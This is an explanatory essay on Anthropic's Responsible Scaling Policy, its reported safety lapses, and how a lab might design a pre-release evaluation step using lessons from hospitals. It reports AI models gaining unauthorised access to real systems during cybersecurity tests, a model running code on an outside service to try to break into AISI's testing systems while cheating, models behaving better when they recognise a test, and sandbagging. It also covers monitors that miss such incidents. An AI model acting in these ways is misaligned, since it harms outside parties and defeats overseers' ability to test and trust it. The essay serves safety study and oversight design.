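Anthropic has had a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its specialists evaluate the models and draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in the reasoning. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, normally see the report only after that decision.

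One contributor to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a forum discussion of the 2024 policy, objected that a chief executive is "hugely incentivized" to release models. Another replied that the two officers would only approve or reject a report arguing that a model was below a danger threshold. That reply is weaker now, because version 3.4 also gives them the final decision on development and deployment plans.

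Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer. Complaints about the officer can go to a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate reports, protect the people who make them, and update the board every quarter. In February 2026 it also gave employees a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation, according to its log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). That should help a junior engineer who is unsure, but only if the engineer has noticed a possible problem.

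About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review does not cover whether the procedures achieved anything.

### Four shortfalls in the first year

Anthropic published the results of its first compliance review in October 2024. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) outlines them, and the log of policy updates has the details.

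| What fell short | Anthropic's explanation | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff finished a set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline | They used the time to improve the tests | Extended the interval to six months |
| Staff replaced the policy's placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy | The new tests were better, and the policy was ambiguous | Clarified the wording |
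| Some tests left out standard ways of drawing out a model's abilities | The risk of badly underestimating the model was low | Began tracking such gaps |
| Tests in one area were not designed to establish a sixfold margin of scale below a danger threshold | Existing methods could not predict the margin confidently | Replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement |

The late evaluations are the easiest failure to understand, but the third one could matter more. One of the missing techniques was best-of-N, in which testers let a model try a task several times and keep the best answer. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task on 20% of attempts. The chance that it succeeds at least once in ten attempts is

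$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

A tester who allowed one attempt would probably record a failure, while a patient criminal would probably succeed.

Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. It concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed to track its own compliance better, and it advertised for someone to coordinate the many teams involved. Tracking works for obligations somebody has written down, such as a deadline, but the later failures were in places nobody was tracking.

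### Eleven months without biological-weapons filters

In May 2025 Anthropic began releasing models with classifiers that automatically block help with biological weapons. These classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms, where outside contractors talk to the models and rate their answers, until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in its Risk Report of 14 August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the report.

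The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use, which switched off the blocking on contractors' conversations. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kinds of attacker that Anthropic worries about. Anthropic acknowledged that such an attacker could probably have got a job testing the models.

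It is unclear how Anthropic first noticed the gap. An outside tip in April 2026 alerted it to another failure on the same platforms, in which a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. The Next Web does not connect that tip to the missing filters.

Routine checks missed the problem partly because the flag that switched off the blocking also switched off the logging, which left no records of suspicious conversations to review. Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February while the filters were still off, also did not cover the platforms as a source of risk. Despite that omission, an employee checking the report against the policy could have found every section complete.

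The lack of alerts was itself a clue. When Anthropic later had a Claude model search the contractors' messages, it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, or about 25 a week over the eleven months. If working filters had raised alerts at that rate, and the alerts were independent, the chance of a week without any would have been

$$e^{-25} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-11}$$

Most of the flagged transcripts came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Such tests come in bursts, so weeks without a flag would be much more common than this figure suggests, but eleven months without one would not be. An alarm that goes off when a filter reports nothing for too long could have exposed the problem early.

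The lapse probably did no harm. After setting aside its own teams' work and the deliberate tests, Anthropic had 62 flagged transcripts left. Staff read all of them, plus 30 of the deliberate tests chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. They relied on the model to choose which conversations to read, so they could have missed misuse that it didn't flag. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". It also concluded that there were now more likely to be similar problems it didn't know about.

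Anthropic had already found some missed steps, and Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) discusses several that the company disclosed in the same document. Anthropic had meant to keep transcripts from experiments on deceptive models out of its training data, but its filters were misconfigured "for several model generations without anyone noticing". Mowshowitz would have expected mistakes at least this bad and gives Anthropic credit for publishing them. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so these disclosures are not evidence that Anthropic makes more mistakes than other companies.

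### Tests with an open internet connection

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in cybersecurity evaluations that one outside partner, Irregular, had built. In each, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real computer systems outside the test.

Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access, but nobody had confirmed this, and the test machines were online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies and reports that neither knew about the open connection until late July. The earliest incident took place in January.

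Anthropic acknowledges that carefully validating every route to the internet before the tests, or monitoring the tests live, would have helped reveal the error sooner. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Sampling is a poor way to find a rare event. The first three incidents involved six runs among the 141,006 that Anthropic later searched. If reviewers had sampled 10% of the runs at random, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been

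$$1 - 0.9^6 \approx 0.47$$

With a 1% sample it would have been about 6%. But anyone who had tried to open an outside web page from the test machines would have found the connection immediately.

Anthropic's spring security drive did not help because the company overlooked evaluations, especially third-party ones. Anthropic began searching for incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own testing incident. It stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by the next day.

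The search missed some transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR to review, staff found another set of tests that had been online, including the January incident. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that it had then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. A Claude model reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged and found no other cases as serious.

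These failures look like slips, but a prior warning could change that. In a follow-up letter, Representative Casar's office complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of such a risk. If someone had, Anthropic would also need to explain why nobody acted, just as OpenAI needs to explain why nobody acted on its alerts in May and June.

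Anthropic's remedies mostly make the safeguards depend less on people remembering them. A new classifier looks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape the test. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has asked outside testers working with less-restricted models to keep evaluations offline by default, verify the configuration before every evaluation, and monitor each run live. It is also building controls to stop its own employees from accidentally running models with weaker safeguards.

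Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch behaviour like that in the incidents. But a separate set of monitors, which reads transcripts afterwards, would have missed one of the first three incidents. Hindsight may have inflated the live monitors' result, as it may have inflated OpenAI's estimate for its own monitoring.

### Dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic's most controversial change to its safety procedures was deliberate. The original policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or release potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 removed the unilateral commitment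 in February 2026.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models if necessary in two situations. In one, it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. In the other, all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. Many situations fit neither description. For example, if several companies are closely matched and one of them is careless, Anthropic has not promised to wait, although it says it would strongly consider a pause.

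Anthropic argues that the total danger depends on every developer. If careful companies stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones determine how fast AI develops, and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive likewise said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet faced this situation, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

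Many outsiders saw the change as a broken promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless, and asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. The old promise was valuable largely because it would have applied when stopping would hurt Anthropic. Competition is the most predictable reason stopping would hurt, so a promise that makes an exception for competition offers much less protection.

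The critics are right that the new policy is weaker, but Anthropic could also be right that pausing alone would do little good. How much good a pause would do depends on how far ahead Anthropic is and whether the pause would persuade rivals or governments to act. Neither side has much evidence on this. Anthropic has since paused some work without any promise requiring it, including higher-risk training for several weeks after the July incidents. Those pauses set the company back much less than the open-ended halt that the old policy could have required.

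### Breaking a rule and rewriting it

In 2024, Anthropic finished its evaluations three days late, a breach that anyone could see by checking the date against the policy. If a company rewrites the rule first, it can do the same thing and still comply. Employees then have no violation to report, and a reviewer who checks only whether the company followed its procedures will find nothing wrong.

Anthropic followed its own process for changing rules, in which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the Trust, and the company publishes the differences. Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy. Dropping the pause commitment was therefore formally a revision, even if people who had relied on the promise reasonably felt that Anthropic had broken it.

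Rules need rewriting when they do harm, as the Joint Commission's four-hour antibiotic deadline for pneumonia did. Anthropic had a similar reason for lengthening its evaluation interval from three months to six, since it found that the shorter interval led teams to test often instead of thoroughly. But it made the change just after missing the deadline, and deadlines stop being binding if an organisation moves them whenever it misses them.

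Timing helps show whether a change to a safety rule is defensible. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment before the commitment had forced it to stop, so people could argue about the principle without a finished model waiting for release. Its change to the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons is harder to defend. The old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" attackers. Since May 2026, the threshold has covered only models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In August Anthropic reported that its models might give relevant attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, as Anthropic argues, but some of its models might have crossed the old threshold.

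Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes relax a rule, because otherwise they would never dare to write a strict one. But he wants them to honour a threshold even when they think a case shouldn't count, because people rushing towards a release will find reasons to exempt it. A company could act on this by applying a relaxed rule only to models it has not yet begun testing.

### Remedies for slips

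The other failures were different because nobody at Anthropic had decided that contractors should have unfiltered access or that the tests should be online. The table lists checks that might have caught these failures.

| Failure | How long it lasted | What brought it to light | A check that might have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological filters off for contractors | About 11 months | Unclear | Sending a test question through every platform |
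| Evaluations online by mistake | January to July 2026, at least intermittently | A search after OpenAI's disclosure | Trying to reach the internet before each run |
| Training-data filters misconfigured | Several model generations | An investigation of a recent model's odd behaviour | Planting marked documents and seeing whether the filters remove them |

Software can run all three checks and halt the process if one fails. But an automatic check has to be independent of the safeguard it checks. Suppose a filter is off on 1% of a company's platforms and logging is off on 1%. Both will be off on about one platform in 10,000 if they fail independently, but on one in 100 if a single flag controls both, as at Anthropic.

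A second reader can question assumptions that the first did not notice making. METR (2026) reviewed only the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report, and expected the company to revise the public version. Even a reader of the whole report might not have asked about platforms it left out. Outside review also helped indirectly, because Anthropic found the fourth incident while preparing transcripts for METR. METR has since agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

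For the August report, Anthropic also used a Claude model as a second reader, with access to internal messages, documents and code. In 24 minutes it produced three criticisms, including that one section was more reassuring than the full record justified. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair, but did not revise the report to address them. A model can read far more than a person in that time, but Anthropic should not rely on a Claude model alone to judge the safety of Claude models. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review since April, but had not done so for this report.

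Drills test whether a safeguard works from start to finish. An Anthropic employee could log in as a contractor each week, ask a question that the filter should block, and see whether an alert reaches anyone. A weekly drill on every platform would have cut the eleven-month gap to about a week. Anthropic already does something similar with its internal monitoring. A METR staff member deliberately attacked it and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic also asks its testing partners to have a model try to break out of a test environment, under close supervision, before the real evaluation begins.

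Persuasion changes what people intend to do, so it would have done little to prevent any of these failures. An engineer completely convinced that biological weapons are dangerous would still have assumed that the filters were on. More training on why the filters matter might even have strengthened that assumption, because people would not expect colleagues who cared so much about the filters to leave them off.

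Persuasion may be more useful for another problem Anthropic found in the spring. Automated monitors had flagged faulty training tasks, some of which rewarded models for cheating, but human reviewers dismissed some flags as false alarms and left the tasks in use. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It could also show reviewers how many flags they dismissed turned out to be correct.

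## Introducing an evaluation step in an AI lab: what carries over from hospitals

Suppose an AI lab gives its staff about 20 new models or major updates a year. It decides that each must first go through a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer systems, or do serious damage on its own. Several senior engineers think this is a waste of time because no earlier model has turned out to be dangerous.

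The evaluation step comes before staff use because employees often work with a model long before the public does. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Some models are never released, so an evaluation before public release would miss them. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic intends to keep one model, somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, for internal use only. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, AI companies' rules for broad staff use ranged from no formal requirements to the same risk management as for a public release.

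### Who writes the procedure

The lab's safety team should set a few requirements and let the people who run evaluations write the rest, as Michigan's intensive-care units wrote their own checklists around five fixed steps. Four requirements would cover failures that AI companies have already had. First, testers would try to reach the internet from the test machines before each run, because Anthropic's outside partner ran tests online for months without knowing it. Second, they would give the model at least ten attempts at each task, since some of Anthropic's early tests left out repeated attempts. Third, they would use a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests. Fourth, a reviewer from outside the team that built the model would read the results before other staff get access, with enough time to ask for more tests. OpenAI's reviewers barely had that time with GPT-4o.

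The writing group should include engineers who will have to wait for the results, including at least one respected sceptic. Harvard's anaesthetists accepted compulsory monitoring from a committee of colleagues, while English intensive-care staff distrusted a programme run by a government agency. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* also gives modest support. In this trial, researchers used a user-centred process to develop prescribing alerts for blood-thinning drugs, and only one prescriber asked to be left out, although doctors could ignore the alerts without opting out.

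### What to show the doubters

The engineers' clean record, like a surgeon's, is weak evidence that they don't need a safety procedure. If one model in 50 were dangerous, there would still be a 30% chance that all 60 models a lab built over three years were safe.

The lab can offer better evidence by measuring how well its existing informal checks work. Before the evaluation becomes compulsory, the safety team plants faults, such as a test server with an open internet connection or a scoring program that marks correct answers wrong. It then shows the engineers how many they missed. The English intensive-care unit that changed most did so after finding a high infection rate in its own data that nobody had suspected. If the engineers catch every fault, they have a real argument against the new step, and the lab should take it seriously.

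An incident at a respected organisation can also help, as Josie King's story did in Michigan. In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its own cybersecurity evaluations had acted against real people outside the task. Sceptical engineers can't easily dismiss this as a mistake by amateurs, because testing advanced models is the AISI staff's job. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes what the institute changed afterwards.

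Some people will remain unconvinced, like the French head surgeon who attended the checklist training and still opposed the checklist. The lab therefore has to make the evaluation step compulsory and provide staff and computing time for it. New York's sepsis rules and the American veterans' surgical programme both combined compulsion with training, while Ontario left most of the work to each hospital.

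### When the evaluation happens

Surgical teams were least likely to carry out the checklist's final pause, which came while the anaesthetist was waking the patient. An evaluation that starts when a model is finished and everybody is waiting for it comes at a similarly bad time. Evaluators can instead run the slow tests on a nearly finished version and repeat a shorter set on the final one. The shorter wait matters to the engineers because, with 20 models a year, waiting five days for each means 100 working days of using an older model, while waiting two days means 40.

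The lab also has to plan for a bad result. Staff can keep using the previous model, much as OpenAI could have gone back to an earlier GPT-4o. The rule should also allow a named group of evaluators to use the new model on isolated machines, because otherwise they would break the rule by testing it.

### Who can stop, and who can make an exception

For each model, one evaluator should have stop authority, meaning they can keep the gate closed, or close it again later, without proving that the model is dangerous. OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts already puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The evaluator also needs someone to call outside the model team. Michigan's nurses could use their authority partly because they had support from outside the hospital.

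Somebody else should approve the restart, using conditions the lab set when it stopped. Written conditions make it harder to restart out of impatience and reassure engineers that a pause will end. AISI did something similar after its incident, when it paused its highest-risk cybersecurity evaluations and named three changes it would make before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designed the tests. At the start of October it announced that it could resume most evaluation work.

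Some exceptions will be reasonable, such as one for an update that only changes how a model formats its answers. Anyone requesting an exception should have to name a feature of the model that makes the test unnecessary and that other people can check. The neurosurgeons could give this kind of reason when they objected to skin marks. The head of safety should decide, rather than the manager who wants the model.

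An exception without an end date can easily become permanent. *"Antibiotic hardstop" on electronic prescribing* (Galimam, Panozzo and colleagues, 2022) describes an Australian prescribing system that ends antibiotic orders after five days by default, which prompts doctors to review them. A lab could limit each exception to one model version, a named group of staff and ten working days, after which software withdraws access. The lab should also count exceptions, because a rising number means the rule is badly written or people are avoiding it.

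### Watching the work

The lab's software can record that an evaluation took place, but not how hard the testers tried. In the filmed gynaecological operations, teams were recorded as completing far more of the checklist than the video showed. An observer from outside the evaluation team should therefore attend about five of the year's 20 evaluations, chosen at random. The observer could check, for instance, whether testers followed up when the model nearly succeeded at a dangerous task, or whether the reviewer asked any questions.

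Observers should also talk to staff in private. Sydney Von Arx told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". An observer who hopes to work for the lab may be reluctant to criticise it, so the lab could set rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, both of which OpenAI's protocols for outside assessors cover.

### Removing a step that does not help

The safety researchers Rae and Provan distinguish between safety work, which is what an organisation does to manage and demonstrate safety, and the safety of work, which is whether people actually avoid harm. Safety work that does not improve the safety of work is called "safety clutter". According to an earlier paper by Rae and others, summarised in *Safety clutter* (Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026), clutter accumulates because tasks are easier to add than to remove, and because incidents often lead organisations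 to add tasks while few occasions prompt anyone to remove them.

Safety steps can be hard to remove once added, as hospitals have found with drug alerts. "Too many alerts, hard to take out after we put in," said one participant in *A Tool for Evaluating Medication Alerting Systems*. Of the 17 participants who gave an opinion on how well their hospital's alerts worked, eight were negative and two were positive, but none had evidence for their view. A lab that removed steps because staff disliked them would also be acting without evidence of whether those steps worked.

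Raheemy and colleagues held three focus groups with experienced construction safety staff and visited 11 building sites. They distinguish useful steps made wasteful by poor design or delivery from steps that have little value in any form. In an AI lab, a 60-page results report that nobody finishes is probably a useful step delivered badly, and the remedy is a shorter report. Raheemy and colleagues also warn that organisations can cut too broadly and remove real protection.

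Each test in the evaluation should therefore have a review date, say a year after its introduction. The lab keeps the test if it has changed a decision or caught planted faults that the other tests missed. A test that no model has failed may still be useful, for the same reason that the engineers' clean record proves little. If a test looks useless, evaluators can run it for another six months without letting it delay anyone, and drop it if it adds nothing to the other tests.

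The lab should then delete the test from its software, because advice to stop doing something often fails. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care* reviews attempts to end unhelpful medical practices, and only 12 of its 28 studies of electronic alerts had favourable results.

The evidence behind these design choices varies a great deal.

| Choice | Main case behind it | Strength of the evidence |
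|---|---|---|
| Compulsory, with training and resources | New York's sepsis rules | Fairly strong that the whole package helped; no evidence on its parts |
| Fixed core, with details written by users | Michigan's catheter programme | Moderate; the programme probably worked, but nobody isolated this feature |
| Showing doubters their own results | One English intensive-care unit | Weak; a single case |
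| Avoiding the busiest moment | The surgical checklist's final pause | Moderate; a consistent pattern in observational studies |
| Stop authority with outside support | Michigan's nurses | Weak; nobody counted the procedures they stopped |
| Exceptions that expire | Australian antibiotic orders | Weak; borrowed from a different problem |
| Observing as well as recording | Filmed gynaecological operations | Strong that records overstate what people do |
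| Reviewing and retiring steps | The Detroit sepsis protocol | Strong that experts can endorse an unnecessary step; weak on how to remove one |

### Too few releases to count

New York's hospitals admit enough sepsis patients for researchers to detect a change of a few percentage points in the death rate. A lab with 20 releases a year has too few to evaluate its procedure this way.

Suppose that 5% of releases to staff lead to a serious problem, such as the discovery of a dangerous ability after hundreds of people already have the model. The lab hopes the evaluation will halve this to 2.5%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement and accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none. The number of releases it needs in each period is

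$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.05\times 0.95+0.025\times 0.975)}{(0.05-0.025)^2} \approx 900$$

A lab with 20 releases a year would need 45 years of data from before the change and 45 from after to show that the evaluation reduced serious problems. It would see about one serious problem a year without the evaluation and one every two years with it. The chance of a year with no serious problem would be 36% without the evaluation and 60% with it, so neither the engineers nor the safety team could prove their case with one good year.

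Ten labs pooling their data would still need four and a half years of it from before the evaluation step was introduced and another four and a half from after. Models would change so much in nine years that the comparison would mean little, whereas a knee operation in 2006 was much like one in 2008. So the lab has to measure something more common than serious problems.

**Seeded faults** are problems that the lab plants to see whether the procedure catches them. If staff caught half of them before the new procedure and 80% afterwards, the lab would need about 36 faults in each period to detect the improvement, which would take two years at three a month. AISI used a related method to test an automated monitor that looks for cheating by models. It ran the monitor on cases that people had already identified, to estimate how many it missed. In 2025 AISI also used an auditing game to compare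 ten methods of detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by a model. People can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of. For example, a lab would not have planted a single setting that switches off both its filters and its logs if it had never imagined that fault.

**Near misses** happen without anyone planting them. Somebody had misconfigured one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, making it impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert but caused no damage. If a lab's yearly count of such events fell from 40 to 20, chance would be an unlikely explanation, provided the events were independent.

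The lab should count near misses by searching its logs, because staff report only some of them, as Pennsylvania's hospitals found with wrong-site surgery. It should also use the same search method throughout so that counts from different periods are comparable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search missed a group of transcripts because it relied on an AI agent to find the relevant ones. If a lab improves its search, it should run the new version on old logs too. Otherwise, an increase caused by better detection will look like a decline in safety.

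**Repeat evaluations** by outsiders can show how much the lab's own testers miss. Suppose the inside team finds 12 weaknesses in a model, and an outside team that has not seen those results finds 10, of which 6 are the same. If the two teams searched independently, the estimated total is

$$\frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

Together they found 16, so about four probably remain. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations, but here it tends to give too low a figure because some weaknesses are harder for everybody to find than others. The main obstacle is giving an outside team access to the same version of the model and enough time with it.

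All of these measures can improve without reducing harm. BetterBirth's coaches got birth attendants to follow good practice more closely, but outcomes for mothers and babies did not improve. A lab could likewise become excellent at catching planted faults and still miss a real one that causes harm.

### When the model recognises the test

Hospital staff may take more care when they know that someone is watching. In an AI lab, the model being tested can sometimes react to the test too, which a patient's blood sample can't do. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of test cases. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make models monitorable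 are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

A model may suspect it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would, so the effect on behaviour matters more than the suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an online critique of Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2, notes that awareness of testing shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the company's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Its main complaint is that Anthropic barely estimates how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

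A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behavior. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, when tempted to take a forbidden shortcut, took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single added line, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

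If those rates held generally, the chance of seeing no cheating in 20 runs would be

$$0.66^{20} \approx 0.0002 \quad\text{without the line}, \qquad 0.93^{20} \approx 0.23 \quad\text{with it}$$

Evaluators could carry out every step correctly and still give the second model a clean record almost a quarter of the time. Fidelity, which hospitals struggled to improve, is therefore not enough in an AI lab.

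When a model recognises that it is being tested, the results are least reliable for tests of how it chooses to behave. Capability tests are less vulnerable because the model may still do its best, although it could pass as safe by deliberately underperforming. Evaluators can repeat some tests with and without signs of testing and compare the results. They should also give bad results more weight than good ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined the AISI incident and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

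Checking should also continue after a model passes the gate. Twenty people could use a new model for a few days before everyone else gets it, while the lab watches how it behaves in real work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses that involve tools.

### When AI agents run the tests

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do some of the work that a lab's procedures cover. Anthropic, for example, used a Claude model to review millions of transcripts after its testing incidents. Resentment of paperwork isn't a problem with agents, but a team of them can still neglect a step.

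In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single agents and teams of nine (one project manager and eight programmers) to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. With the less capable Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point.

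Agents in teams tended to stay within their own part of the job. They were less likely to test the whole program or to fix a harmful result they found. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. The same behaviours appeared on a second task, recommending news articles, but explained the gap less well.

Several obvious remedies, including having agents review each other's work and telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety, did not reliably close the gap. Naming one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any file, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 26 percentage points over an ordinary team, although results were uneven on two of the five models. The most reliable arrangement combined the safety lead with a written safety specification, for a gain of about 32 points.

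Like Michigan's nurses, the safety lead had a specific duty to check and the authority to act. The nurses also needed protection from angry doctors, which an agent presumably does not. For its evaluations, a lab could give one agent the job of checking the whole test, with the four fixed requirements as its written specification, and have a person review the result. The study used only Claude models, and its agents were writing software and consulting proposals rather than running safety tests. The lab should therefore plant faults in its agents' work to see whether the arrangement also works for safety tests.

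### Could the lab automate the step and skip persuasion?

Nobody at Anthropic objected to the safeguards that failed there, so persuasion could not have prevented the failures. This suggests a simpler plan, in which software withholds each new model until its evaluation is complete, whatever the engineers think of the evaluation. Supporters of this plan can also argue that persuasion wears off, since birth attendants in the BetterBirth trial used the checklist much less after the coaches had left.

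Medicine has tried automation on a large scale with computerised drug alerts. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies and found that 58 reported better prescribing. Most of the studies were weak, and randomised trials found a benefit less often (8 of 13) than the others did (50 of 56). Only 11 of the 69 studies reported patient outcomes, and seven of those found an improvement.

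Doctors override most of these alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found override rates from 46% to 96%. The doctors were often right, so these rates don't prove that experts will ignore a machine they don't believe in. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* judged 68% of overrides appropriate in a sample of drug-interaction alerts from the 62 prescribers who overrode most often. But *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, which studied drugs that are risky for patients with poor kidney function, found that doctors overrode 78% of the alerts and that only 29% of the sampled overrides were appropriate.

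A lab's gate would close only 20 times a year, but making a warning rare does not ensure that people take it seriously. Defenders of automation may answer that doctors see too many alerts, and volume does seem to matter. In the kidney study, prescribers who triggered more than 20 kidney alerts in three years overrode about 90% of them. But those who triggered 20 or fewer still overrode 70% on average.

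They can also answer that most alerts are soft stops, which a doctor can dismiss with a click. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* explains that a hard stop blocks the order, sometimes until the doctor takes a step such as consulting a pharmacist. A hard stop is closer to what a lab would build, but it can do harm when the rule is wrong for the case. Bell and colleagues describe a trial of a nearly hard stop on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with a particular antibiotic. The researchers ended the trial early after the alert delayed treatment that four patients needed, though the delays did not lead to a bad outcome.

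Software also has trouble judging quality. It can confirm that a results file exists, but an engineer who thinks the evaluation is pointless can produce one with very little effort. Unlike doctors, engineers at an AI lab may be able to rewrite the block itself. The lab can require two people to approve any change to the block, but this helps only if the second person reads the change first.

The lab should therefore automate every check that software can do: that the test machines are offline, that testers used the final version and made all ten attempts, that the reviewer has signed, and that no exception has expired. The lab still has to persuade people to test hard, read ambiguous results honestly and keep the software working.

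The block also needs an emergency route, for example if staff need the new model to repair a security hole that attackers are already using. Two people outside the model team could lift the block for 24 hours while the evaluation continues. They would have to give a reason, and the lab should hold them to it. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors in a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of drug-interaction alerts, and that the most common reason given was "Will Monitor as Recommended". If someone at the lab gives that reason, the software can switch on the monitoring before it releases the model.
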